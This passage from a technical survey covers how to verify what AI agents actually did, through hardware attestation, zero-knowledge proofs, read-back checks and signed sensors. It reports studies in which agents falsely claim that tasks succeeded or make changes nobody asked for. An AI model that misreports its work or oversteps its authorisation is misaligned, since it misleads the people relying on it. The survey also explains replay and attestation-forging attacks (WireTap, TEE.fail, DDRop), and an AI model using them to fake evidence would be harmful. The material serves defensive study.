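Each of these systems produces its own kind of evidence, which a verifier needs special software to read. Several projects instead use the IETF's general roles and formats for attestation. One defines an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's own crew, and proposes tying it to hardware attestation, which would serve as the sealed flight recorder.

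The flight recorder here is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurements of the software a computer has loaded. Software can add to one of the chip's registers but cannot overwrite it:

```
new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)
```

The final value therefore depends on everything loaded and the loading order. On request, the chip signs its registers together with a few bytes that the caller supplies. Sokolov puts a hash of the action's outcome and a nonce in those bytes, so nobody can later attach the signature to a different outcome.

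None of the published tests ran on a real chip. In the first, Sokolov used a TPM simulated in software, an invented record and a simplified verifier. The verifier accepted the unaltered record and detected a swapped model measurement, a replayed signature and a forged outcome. Sokolov's follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), tested Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier, but kept the simulated TPM. Sokolov planned a test with real hardware for July 2026, but the August paper reports no results from one.

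The follow-up stored the outcome's hash in a register, and the verifier compared the registers with a reference value computed in advance. The verifier therefore had to know the correct outcome beforehand, which is impractical for a payment whose result nobody knows yet. The earlier arrangement avoids this problem, but neither arrangement stops a runtime from recording a false outcome. Preventing that would require the chip to measure the runtime itself and someone to check that the runtime's code records outcomes accurately.

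The method is still a proposal. Sokolov (2026) submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, whose sixth revision is dated August 31, 2026. TRACE, a larger effort, is an open specification for hardware-attested records of agents' activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others, and TRACE uses the same IETF roles and token format.

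A token can follow a standard format without being produced by hardware. In Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an organisation that receives a request from another organisation's agent also receives a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt, in the IETF token format. In a simulation that ran similar checks without signed reports, the checks stopped every attempt to swap the model, replace a tool or edit the prompt. Without the checks, no swapped model was caught, because the substitute did the job normally. But the report comes from the caller's own host, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. The report is therefore useful for catching unauthorised changes inside an honest organisation, but much less useful against a host that falsifies it.

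### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs that a model produced a particular output from a particular input need neither a notary nor a special chip. These zero-knowledge proofs of inference identify the model by a commitment to its weights, and anyone can check one without rerunning the model. (As Allen and colleagues point out, people often use "zero-knowledge" for any short proof of a computation, even one that hides nothing.)

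The price is enormous. Grigor and colleagues compare a web proof for a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, which took about 3 seconds per message, with a zero-knowledge proof for LeNet-5, a tiny image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters. The zero-knowledge proof took about 15 seconds per output. They estimate the cost of each method as a multiple of the time without any proof:

| Method | What it proves about the model's output | Whom the verifier must trust | Time |
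|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | The provider's server sent it | The provider and the notary | 2–5× |
| Model in an enclave | The measured code and model produced it | The hardware maker | 1–1.3× |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model computed it from this input | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100–10,000× |

These estimates date from the end of 2025, and faster methods may change the last row. A web proof cannot show that a provider has substituted a cheaper model under the same name, because the response did come from the provider's server. A zero-knowledge proof could show this, but for a private model the provider would have to produce the proof.

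Better proofs of inference would be little help to the company with the invoice. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, which means that an output came from running a program on an input, from data integrity, which means that the program fetched its outside data correctly. A zero-knowledge proof of inference covers the computation. It could show that the model asked for a payment of $142 and wrote "payment sent" after reading the word "accepted", but not that the payment company sent that word, since the host could have typed it into the transcript. To rule that out, the host would still need an enclave or a notary for the tool call.

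### Old proofs

An authentic record can still be out of date. Suppose the company pays the same supplier $142 every month. The host could skip November's payment and present October's trace, and every signature would still be valid. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET has no protection against this. The company could detect it if the request contained the invoice number, but many tool calls, such as a request for an account balance, are identical each time.

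The usual remedy is for the relying party to send a nonce that the evidence must include. The verifier also has to check the nonce, and Sokolov found that Veraison did not always do so. Veraison issued a fresh nonce for every session and repeated it in its results, which made them look current. But its code for one type of TPM evidence never compared that nonce with the one the chip had signed, so an old signature still received the verdict "affirming" when it was resubmitted.

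Sokolov concluded from the source code that a second type of TPM evidence had the same gap, while three types from other hardware did not. The fix was one line of code and a short rule that compares the two nonces. With both in place, Veraison rejected the same signature when it was replayed. A Veraison contributor then proposed a change that makes the signed nonce available for comparison, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the rule, so operators who want the protection have to add one.

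As published, Proof-of-Guardrail has a similar weakness. Its hash covers the user's input and the agent's response, so if someone asked the same question again, the developer could return an old answer with its old attestation. A user could limit this by rejecting attestations older than a certain age, as Base's contract does with Amazon's, or by including a random number in each question.

### Runs that the host does not show

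A host can also mislead people with proofs that are all genuine and recent. Language models often give different answers to the same question. If VeriTrade's model recommended selling in 30 percent of runs, a host who wanted to sell could run it five times and have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to sell (1 − 0.7⁵). The host would publish that run and discard the rest. Investors would see a valid trace of a decision that the agent usually doesn't make.

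Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only that VET authenticates outputs, not that it makes an agent independent of its host. The host can withhold or delay any result. It also sees each decision before anyone else, so it could buy ether for itself just before VeriTrade does.

A numbered log would make selective reporting harder. If the agent could trade only once an hour, and the enclave gave every run a number the host could not reuse, a jump from run 41 to run 46 would suggest that the host had discarded four results. Omega's counter could support a rule like this within one installation. The investors would also need some assurance that the host was not running a second copy elsewhere with its own log.

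Withheld evidence matters less when the relying party expects a particular result. The company knows it asked for one payment, so it can treat a missing proof as a reason to call the bank. But members of the public following a trading agent may not know how many runs to expect, so they may not notice that a proof is missing.

### Trusting the tool's own server

VET assumes that every model and tool service behaves as documented, and it does not consider services that cooperate with the host. Under that assumption, a genuine response from the payment company is also correct. Omega likewise does not extend its protection to outside services. Its log can show that the agent called a service and what the service returned, but not what happened inside the service.

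Some designs extend attestation to the tool's server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of agents in protected hardware, describes AttestMCP, which adds attestation and message authentication to the tool protocol MCP. According to the survey, tests of Omega showed that an attacker can easily impersonate an MCP server without hardware-backed attestation. This is a danger for agents that find tools through a public directory, where a false payment service could take the $142 and return an authentic "accepted". A well-known payment company, however, already proves its identity with an ordinary web certificate, so attestation would mainly show the agent's owner which program processed the request.

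## From an authentic response to a real effect

An enclave or a notary can show that the payment company returned "accepted" when the agent tried to pay the $142 invoice, but not that the supplier has the money. Similarly, if the agent emails the supplier a payment notice and the email service's API returns "sent", the notice may still bounce or land in a spam folder.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a response channel, which carries the tool's reply to the agent, and an effect channel, through which the action changes the world. The paper calls a tool atomic if its response always matches the change in the system's state, so that an action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many real tools are not atomic. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, or an action with several parts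 can stop halfway while the API reports success.

### What "the action happened" can mean

The statement "the agent paid the invoice" bundles together seven claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The runtime issued the request. A receipt supports this, as long as the relying party trusts whoever signed it.
2. The request reached the right server. The server's certificate identifies it, and an authentic reply to this particular request shows that the request arrived.
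3. The server sent this response. A web proof or the signature of an enclave proxy supports this.
4. The server's own state changed. The payment company now has a $142 payment on its books, or the email service has the message in its outgoing queue. A later query to the same service can show this.
5. The outside consequence followed. The supplier's bank account has the money, or the notice is in the supplier's inbox. The best evidence comes from the supplier's side.
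6. This call caused the consequence. A reference that the company created for this one payment, and that was not there before, supports this.
7. The consequence still holds. This takes another reading at a later date, or a rule that makes the payment final.

Some of the claims can be true while others are false. For example, if the bookkeeper paid the supplier by hand that morning, the supplier has the money even though the runtime never sent a request.

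Proving which program the server runs does not establish the later claims either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about the credentials that cloud systems issue to running programs, which it says cover "the container and not the content".

### What "accepted" and "sent" promise

Web servers attach a three-digit status code to every response. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) is the Internet Standard that defines these codes. According to its text, as copied in the documentation of parlov, the code 202, "Accepted", means that the server has accepted the request for processing but has not finished processing it. The server may never act on the request, because a later check may disallow it. The standard calls the response "intentionally noncommittal".

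HTTP's 202 Accepted status code lets a server accept work for a process that runs, say, once a day, without keeping the connection open until then. HTTP has no way to send a second status code afterwards, so the response should describe the request's current status and point to a status monitor where the client can check its progress.

Suppose the payment company answers with a 202 at 10:14 and processes its payments at midnight. At 10:15, not even the payment company knows whether the payment will go through. An agent that then writes "payment sent" claims more than its evidence supports, even though the response is authentic. A careful agent would write "payment accepted for processing" and follow the link to the status monitor.

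An email API's documentation defines what its "sent" status means. It may mean that the service has queued the message, or that the recipient's mail server has accepted it. Neither confirms that anyone at the supplier has seen it.

Other success codes are stronger evidence that an action took effect, but they are not conclusive. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an API may return a 200 ("OK") after an internal error has stopped part of a compound action. For example, an agent that records an invoice might create the database row but leave the amount blank.

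Some tool calls only read data, so they cannot change anything. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the systems they worked on. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, some agents made only read calls and then reported the task complete. A receipt for each of those calls would have been valid. Among agents that explicitly signal when they are done, such false successes made up 75.8 percent of all failures. False-success rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 89 percent.

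### Reading the effect back

In a read-back, somebody looks at the affected system separately, after the action, to see whether the effect is there. Suppose that the supplier has a customer portal that lists invoices and payments. The company could then check its agent's payment as follows:

1. Before the agent acts, a small checking program logs in to the portal and records that invoice 207 is unpaid.
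2. The checking program generates a fresh random reference, such as 207-K7QX. The runtime must put it in the payment's reference field, which travels with the money.
3. The agent makes the payment.
4. Once the payment has had time to arrive, the checking program logs in to the portal again, with its own login and over a connection that the agent does not control.
5. The program compares the two readings. It confirms the payment if the portal now shows exactly one new payment of $142 with that reference, and lists invoice 207 as paid.

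The first reading rules out a payment that was already there. The fresh reference rules out a different payment of the same amount, such as last month's. The checker needs a separate login because an agent that can alter what the checker reads can make a payment appear when none was made. That login should also be read-only, so the checker can safely repeat the reading.

Mansoor and colleagues formalise the comparison as a postcondition, a test that the state of the system must pass after the action. One of their two test tasks is to record an invoice. For the state S' after an action a, they give the postcondition

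```
C(S') = [row exists]
        and [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id]
        and [row.amount = a.amount]
```

The second and third lines catch a row that exists but is incomplete. The full task also requires the agent to create a matching record and mark it "RECORDED", which this postcondition does not check. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can derive such a test automatically from an API call. Someone who knows the task has to write the test, and can leave something out.

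The right-hand sides have a subtler problem, because a.amount comes from the agent's own request. If the agent misread $142 as $1,420, both the request and the row would contain $1,420, and the test would pass. The company's checking program should therefore take the expected payee and amount from the invoice itself, not the agent's summary of it, and preferably retrieve the invoice from the supplier's billing system.

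### Who does the reading

An agent can catch some errors by checking its own work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. After a successful click or keystroke, the runtime returns a success mark and a new screenshot of the window. The mark means only that the input arrived at the stated place on the screen, so the model has to judge from the screenshot whether the input had the intended effect. After saving a document, the agent can also read the file back from disk, because the screen shows only the application's rendering of the document.

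Reading the file is better evidence than looking at the screen, but the same model still judges the result. A model that misunderstood the task is likely to misjudge the file as well. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated robot and compared what each model reported it had achieved with the state of the simulated world. All but one of the models sometimes reported success after a failure, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude was the exception because it did not fail any trials.

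Using a second model as a judge does not necessarily help. Advani found that model judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete, and agents write such messages when they falsely report success. Judges also gave credit for long, complicated sequences of actions. A judge that reads only the agent's transcript inherits the agent's mistakes. A short program can instead query a database for a specific payment reference, so the closing message doesn't affect its result.

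### Whose system to read

The company could query the payment company, its own bank or the supplier. These show different things. The payment company's records show that it processed an instruction, the company's bank statement shows that $142 left the account, and the supplier's records show that the money arrived. Likewise, the "sent" folder of an email account shows what the sender handed over, while the recipient's inbox shows what got through. The recipient's system is usually the better choice because it is closest to the effect that the relying party cares about. (SteamTrade follows the same principle by reading the gaming platform's own record of the trade.)

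Getting access is harder, because the company has no login for the supplier's bank account and few suppliers would grant one. The supplier could instead send a signed acknowledgement, or a web proof of the one line in its bank statement that shows the payment.

The supplier also has an interest in the answer. A supplier who confirms a payment gives up its claim to $142, so its confirmation is strong evidence. A denial is weaker evidence, since a dishonest supplier could deny the payment to collect twice. If the supplier says nothing has arrived, the company's own bank statement and the payment company's records become useful again, because they can show where the money went.

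### Delays and lost responses

A read-back can miss a real change if it comes too early. Many large systems store several copies of their data and take a while to update them all, so a query just after a change may reach a copy that does not have it yet. Bank transfers take even longer. For this reason, the verifier that Mansoor and colleagues describe can return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". If a transfer has not appeared, the company's checker might return "unknown" for the first two working days and "false" after that.

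The agent has to decide what to do in the meantime. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, explains why a better model cannot always solve this. Suppose that the connection drops after the agent has sent the payment request. In one history, h, the payment went through and the response got lost. In another, h', the request never arrived. Write Γ for what the agent observes and A for the set of actions that would be safe to take next. Wang calls the situation ambiguous when

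```
Γ(h) = Γ(h')    and    A(h) ∩ A(h') = ∅
```

The agent sees the same timeout in both histories, but no single next step is safe in both. Paying again would pay the supplier twice in h, and doing nothing would leave the invoice unpaid in h'. More reasoning cannot help the agent decide, because what it sees does not show which history it is in.

Wang describes two solutions. A read-back lets the agent tell which of the two histories it is in. An idempotency key, a code that identifies one intended action, lets the agent safely repeat the request in either history, because the payment company carries out only one request per key.

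The second method works only if the service supports such keys and the runtime reuses the right one. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a rounded time. If the runtime crashed and recomputed the key after the rounded time had changed, the retry would carry a new key and the company might pay twice. Two genuine payments with identical details, made close together, would share a key, and the service would drop one of them. The company could avoid both problems by storing the random reference before the agent acts and using it as the key.

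Wang tested both methods in experiments with deliberate faults, running agents from three model families on six sets of tasks and changing only the tool interface. Interfaces with idempotency and similar safeguards reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Checking the postcondition reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 points, although this benefit varied widely between models.

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that combines both methods and checks for the effect before retrying. In 300 simulated runs with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, the wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions, and about as many tasks succeeded as without it. The comparison agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking anything, so the results don't show whether the wrapper would improve on an agent that already checks before retrying.

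The algorithm published by Mansoor and colleagues guards against retries more than it tests effects. It checks the postcondition only when the response is ambiguous. If the tool reports success, the algorithm returns success without checking, so it would miss an action that returns a 200 but is only half finished, which they themselves warn about. When its retries run out, it returns "failure" even if the last check was "unknown". A bookkeeper who saw "failure" might well pay the invoice by hand, and the supplier could end up with $284.

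A missing effect can be the correct outcome. For example, if the supplier cancelled the invoice while the agent was preparing the payment, the agent should not pay. Wang therefore scores whether an agent reached the requested state separately from whether it acted correctly, and counts a justified refusal as correct.

### Cause and persistence

Two readings of the portal can show that a payment arrived between them, but not that the agent's call caused it. The bookkeeper may have paid in the meantime. The random reference settles most such cases, because nobody outside the process knows it. But a dishonest host does know it, and could have an employee make the payment and then charge for an agent's work. The bookkeeper might not mind, since the supplier is paid either way, but a customer testing whether the agent works would be misled.

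Many effects cannot carry a reference. Suppose a website goes down, an agent restarts the server, and the site comes back two minutes later. A reading of the site shows that it works again, and a receipt shows that the restart ran. But the site might have recovered anyway. One incident is not enough to tell whether the restart fixed it, so the site's owner would have to compare many outages with and without a restart.

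Every reading also describes a single moment. The supplier's bank may reject the transfer the next morning, and a credit card holder can dispute a payment weeks later. The company can treat the invoice as provisionally paid and schedule another reading for after the last deadline for reversing the payment. It could also choose a payment method whose rules make transfers final after a fixed time, and rely on those rules instead of the reading.

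Changes to software settings have no such date. If an agent turns on a firewall rule, another program or a colleague may turn it off an hour later. Whoever relies on the rule has to decide how long it needs to last and keep checking for that long.

### Actions that leave nothing to read

Some actions leave no record that a checker could consult. If the agent phones the supplier about a late delivery, phone records can confirm that the call took place, but not what the agent said. If the company asks its agent to delete a former customer's data, a query can show that the main database no longer contains it, but can't rule out a copy somewhere else.

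*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), a proposal for engineering reliable agents, requires separate confirmation that a finished action has changed the world, such as an automatic callback from the service or the user's explicit approval. After a phone call, this may have to come from a person, and the supplier can say what it heard. A person's confirmation works less well for the deleted data, because the user can't see the missing copies any better than the checker can.

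### Showing that nothing else happened

A read-back checks only for the requested effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested for other effects, using tasks in which an agent could reach the goal and also do something nobody had requested. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's urgent email about API timeouts, and the company's support system also contains an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models replied to the email and then commented on the ticket.

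A checker that looked only for the reply would have marked all four as successful. The benchmark caught the extra comment because it lists the changes that each task authorises and compares that list with everything the agent changed. People may disagree about what belongs on the list, and many managers would be glad of the comment. The benchmark counts it as unauthorised because the request didn't cover the ticket, even though the ticket is about the same subject. It labels the change as internal to distinguish it from a mistake such as emailing the wrong customer.

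This comparison works in a benchmark because everything the agent can change is in a few simulated databases. A company would need a complete record of what its agent changed, but a log only covers the actions that pass through it. Limiting what the agent can do is usually more practical. If the agent's login for the payment service allows only one payment of up to $150 to a supplier on an approved list, the bookkeeper does not have to prove that the agent made no payment of $10,000. The bookkeeper still has to trust the payment service to enforce the limit.

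### Sensors that sign their readings

Verifying an effect in the physical world requires a sensor. For example, a contract that pays a courier for delivering vaccines at the right temperature depends on a thermometer, and the courier has a financial interest in a good reading.

Ledger's *Hardware Pythias* (2016) is an early proposal for such cases. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, gives the example of a car insurer that rewards careful drivers. A driver could cheat by feeding the speed tracker a simulated signal or attaching it to another car. The proposed device has a private key and signs each reading together with a nonce. If the device detects tampering, such as an attempt to move it, it wipes its key and can't sign anything again.

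Ledger acknowledges that its proposal does not remove the need for trust. Somebody has to supervise the installation to make sure the device measures the right thing, and inspect a random sample of devices later. A later design for monitoring refrigerated goods, *Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains*, likewise relies on hardware that disables itself when someone physically attacks it. The paper assumes this protection and does not test it.

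### A vaccine box with an enclave

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Extending On-chain Trust to Off-chain*, built a working monitor for vaccine shipments. People often enter shipping records by hand, so the records may not show that a vaccine got too warm or froze. The monitor sits inside the insulated box and has a light sensor, a temperature sensor and a GPS receiver. These are wired to the secure part of a microcontroller that costs about $40. The secure part works as a small enclave that the rest of the chip can call but not modify.

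At regular intervals, the enclave reads the sensors, signs the values and sends them over the mobile network to a blockchain. It also checks them against expected values. Light inside the box means someone has opened it, a temperature outside the permitted range means the vaccine may have spoiled, and a position too far from every checkpoint means the driver has left the route. In any of these cases, the enclave immediately sends a signed alarm.

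If the network fails, the enclave keeps up to five unsent records and adds them to the next successful message. Liu and colleagues set this limit because a long silence could give an attacker time to extract the signing key, which they estimate would take at least 100 seconds. But the limit can also rule out a monitor that nobody has tampered with. With a record every 10 seconds, a van that lost its signal for a minute would arrive with a monitor that nobody should trust, even though nothing had happened to the vaccine.

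To test the monitor, the researchers strapped the box to the back of a motorcycle and rode along a suburban street. They unplugged the antenna twice, for 20 and 30 seconds, to simulate jamming, and opened the box near the end of the ride. The monitor produced 92 records. It failed to send seven while the antenna was unplugged, but delivered them all afterwards. The light sensor registered the opening, and the temperature inside rose from 14 to about 24 degrees Celsius. On average, sensing and signing took 84 milliseconds, transmission took 76 and the blockchain took 54.

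The test shows that the design works on a small scale. The blockchain consisted of six simulated nodes on one computer, and a public one would be much slower. The permitted range was 13 to 15 degrees, whereas hepatitis B vaccine, one of the researchers' own examples, has to stay between 2 and 8. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The ride lasted 688 seconds and produced 92 records, which is about one every 7.5 seconds, not every 10 as stated.

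Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that nobody can tamper with the vaccine without the monitor detecting it, but their discussion is more cautious. The enclave does not authenticate its sensors, so an attacker could replace one with a faulty sensor between two readings. The sensors also cannot detect whether the vials in the box are the original ones. In the published pseudocode, the signature covers the sensor values but not the time, so the server that posts the records could attach an old reading of a cold, dark box to a new time. A signed nonce, as in Ledger's proposal, would make the reuse visible.

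### Truthful readings of arranged surroundings

Better electronics would fix only some of these problems. A light sensor correctly detects darkness whether the box is closed or somebody has opened it in a dark room.

A case in Paris shows what this can mean for an oracle. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* reports that in April 2026, users of Polymarket, a prediction market, twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in the city. The official daily temperature comes from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. After examining the data and inspecting the station, Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting on each of the two days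 was more than double the typical volume for such contracts that month. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentioned guesses that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, but no method had been proved by then.

If someone did warm the sensor, it correctly measured the hot air around it. An oracle could have fetched the figure from the weather service over an authenticated connection and signed it in an enclave, and every proof would have been valid. In *TeeMAF*, Liu, Lee and Qiao (2026) criticise existing oracle services for not checking the source. They propose a signing key that only code in an enclave can use, as in Town Crier, but this would not have helped if the sensor had been warmed.

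An agent's actions can raise the same problem. A building manager who asks an agent to cool a server room and then checks the thermostat learns only the temperature at the thermostat, which may differ from the temperature at the servers.

### How much a positive reading is worth

A simple calculation shows why the checker should be independent of the action. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 95 percent of the agent's payments reach the supplier. If a payment has arrived, the read-back finds it 99 percent of the time. If it has not, the read-back wrongly reports it 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the payment did not arrive despite a positive reading is

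```
         0.05 × 0.02
-----------------------------  ≈  0.001
 0.05 × 0.02  +  0.95 × 0.99
```

or about 0.1 percent. Before the reading it was 5 percent.

Now suppose that the checking program takes the supplier's account number from the agent instead of from the invoice. If the agent misread the number, it paid a stranger, and the checker will look for a payment to that same stranger and find it. Say that half of all failed payments are of this kind, so that the false-positive rate is 50 percent. For 10,000 payments, of which 500 do not arrive, the two checkers compare as follows:

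| | Independent checker | Checker that shares the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2% | 50% |
| Positive readings, money arrived | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Positive readings, money did not arrive | 10 | 250 |
| Chance of no effect after a positive reading | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The second checker is just as good at confirming payments that arrived, so it would look equally reliable in everyday use. But the payments it confirms include about 25 times as many failures. Running it again would not help, because it would look for the same wrong account.

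The result also depends on how many of the payments the company expects to be real before the check. If it expected only half to be real, for instance because the host charges per task and has cheated before, a positive reading from the independent checker would leave a 2 percent chance that a payment was not real, compared with 34 percent for the other checker.

Even when the independent checker finds no payment, there is a 16 percent chance that the supplier has the money. The checker misses 95 of the 9,500 payments that arrived, or 1 percent, and correctly reports as missing 490 of the 500 that did not, so 95 of its 585 negative readings are wrong. The company should read the portal again, or ask the supplier, before it lets the agent pay a second time.

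## Trust in the oracle's hardware

The company's checking program could run in an enclave, so that the supplier and the agent's host could also rely on its readings. A signed reading that $142 had arrived would then be hard to fake, as long as the server's keys stayed secret. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract such keys using equipment costing less than $1,000.

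### From the reading to the machine

Suppose that the enclave runs on an Intel server. Before accepting the reading, the bookkeeper's software checks four signatures:

1. The oracle's key signed the reading.
2. The server's attestation key signed an attestation, which ties the oracle's key to the measurement of the published code. An Intel program on the server, the quoting enclave, holds the attestation key.
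3. The server's certification key signed a certificate for the attestation key. Another Intel program holds the certification key, which belongs to this one machine.
4. Intel signed a certificate for the certification key. Intel's root key is the end of the chain, and the bookkeeper has to take it on trust.

None of these signatures shows who has physical access to the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes between isolating a program, measuring it, and having custody of the machine, which people often confuse. Chip makers provide the isolation and the measurement. Before 2025, one could argue that a valid attestation also covered custody, because nobody could impersonate a genuine machine undetected.

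*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. With an attestation, the bookkeeper therefore no longer has to take the operator's word for which code ran, but has to trust Intel's design, Intel's handling of its root key, and whoever holds the server. Anyone who controlled the root key could certify a machine that does not exist. The survey also raises a suspicion, which it calls speculative, that Intel and AMD keep copies of the secrets built into their chips, which a government could demand.

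### When it helps to move trust

Trusting the oracle's hardware is worthwhile if the oracle is independent of the agent's host, its code is short and public, and nobody who could attack it would gain much from a false reading.

It matters most that someone independent of the host controls the machine running the enclave. A host that runs the enclave on its own server has physical access to the machine and a motive to lie. If the enclave runs in a data centre where the host is only a customer, the host would need help from someone who works there to tamper with the machine. The attestation can look identical in both cases.

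Somebody has to read the code, so it should be public and short. Google publishes and signs the firmware binaries for its protected virtual machines but doesn't publish the source code. Customers can confirm that they are running Google's firmware, but they can't easily find out what it does.

An attacker's possible gain depends on everything that relies on the key. Suppose the host earns 50 cents per task and an attack costs $1,000. The attack wouldn't be worthwhile to fake one payment report, but an extracted key can sign any number of attestations, so it would pay for itself after 2,000 false reports. If the oracle releases money from smart contracts, one false report might be enough. When asked whether a decentralized network of enclaves could be trusted with a billion dollars, the survey's author answered, "No, but I believe we can get there."

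### WireTap and TEE.fail

A server processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. In both attacks, a device placed between the processor and a module records the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same memory address always looks the same. An observer can therefore learn secrets from repeated patterns without breaking the cipher. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger protection to cover up to 1 TB.

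WireTap, an attack disclosed on September 30, 2025, worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. According to the survey, obtaining a signing key took less than 45 minutes, and attestations forged with the key passed Intel's own verification library. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private smart contracts, and received a secret seed meant only for genuine enclaves. They said such a key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

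On October 28, TEE.fail extended the attack to current memory and to TDX, Intel's technology for isolating whole virtual machines. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. According to the survey, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

The researchers then forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements. Intel's standard check gave it the highest status, "UpToDate", and a smart contract from Automata that verifies Intel attestations accepted a forged one on a test network. "UpToDate" means that a machine has the security updates Intel requires, as described in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, but it doesn't show who has the machine.

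On AMD servers, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Extracting signing keys this way is still a serious problem for an oracle, because it would keep its own signing key in such a program.

### Valid signatures on a false reading

Someone with a stolen attestation key does not have to run the oracle's code. The thief could create a key pair on a laptop and use the stolen key to sign an attestation that pairs the new public key with the measurement of the published program. A contract that admits any enclave with a valid attestation would accept the new key. The thief could then sign "invoice 207 paid" without opening the supplier's portal.

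The usual checks would not reveal this. The measurement would match the approved value, the attestation would be recent, and the thief could include any nonce the relying party had sent. Town Crier's authenticity theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes nobody can forge an attestation. A locked server room doesn't help either if the contract accepts other machines, because the thief can steal a key from a server anywhere.

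A contract that accepts only one stored oracle key, as Town Crier's did, is safer because a forged attestation for a new key would not affect it. An attacker would have to extract the oracle's own key from its server. Chuang and colleagues showed that such extraction is also possible by taking a Secret Network node's private key directly from its enclave, without needing the server's certification key. They then used the node's key to obtain the master key for the whole network.

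Anyone can look up last Friday's closing price, so someone would soon notice a false reading of it. A false reading of a company's bank balance would be harder to catch, because only a few people can see the balance. If the supplier complained that no money had arrived, the bookkeeper might well trust the signed, attested reading over the supplier.

Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA graphics processor as their own. A host could do the same to convince customers who rent AI agents that a model is running in protected hardware when it is not.

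Intel can revoke a stolen key only once it knows about the theft, so a key that a thief uses quietly might never be revoked. The TEE.fail researchers had set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists to block them. A verifier with an older list would still accept the fakes. Automata stores copies of Intel's certificates and revocation lists on the blockchain, so its contracts reject a revoked key only after somebody has posted the new list.

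### Outside the threat model

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the attack, repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside its threat model, which sets out the attacks a product is meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The weakness will therefore last as long as servers with those processors are in use.

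The makers have a point, because they designed server enclaves for data centres where the operator provides physical security. But many blockchain projects use enclaves so that users don't have to trust an operator. Some let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere, and a forged attestation does the most damage in those projects.

The TEE.fail study included BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Flashbots, the research company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had used a lab instance. It said production operators must use vetted clouds and that access also depends on a list of approved network addresses.

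The reply is a reasonable defence of the production system, but it relies on the cloud companies' guards and Flashbots' list as well as the enclave. The guards provide real protection. According to the survey, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and it would be hard to attach a device to a live server there without leaving traces. The survey also found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

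### Forging attestations in 2026

Researchers have since found ways to obtain a false attestation without stealing a key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that drops some writes to a server's memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old line still looks valid.

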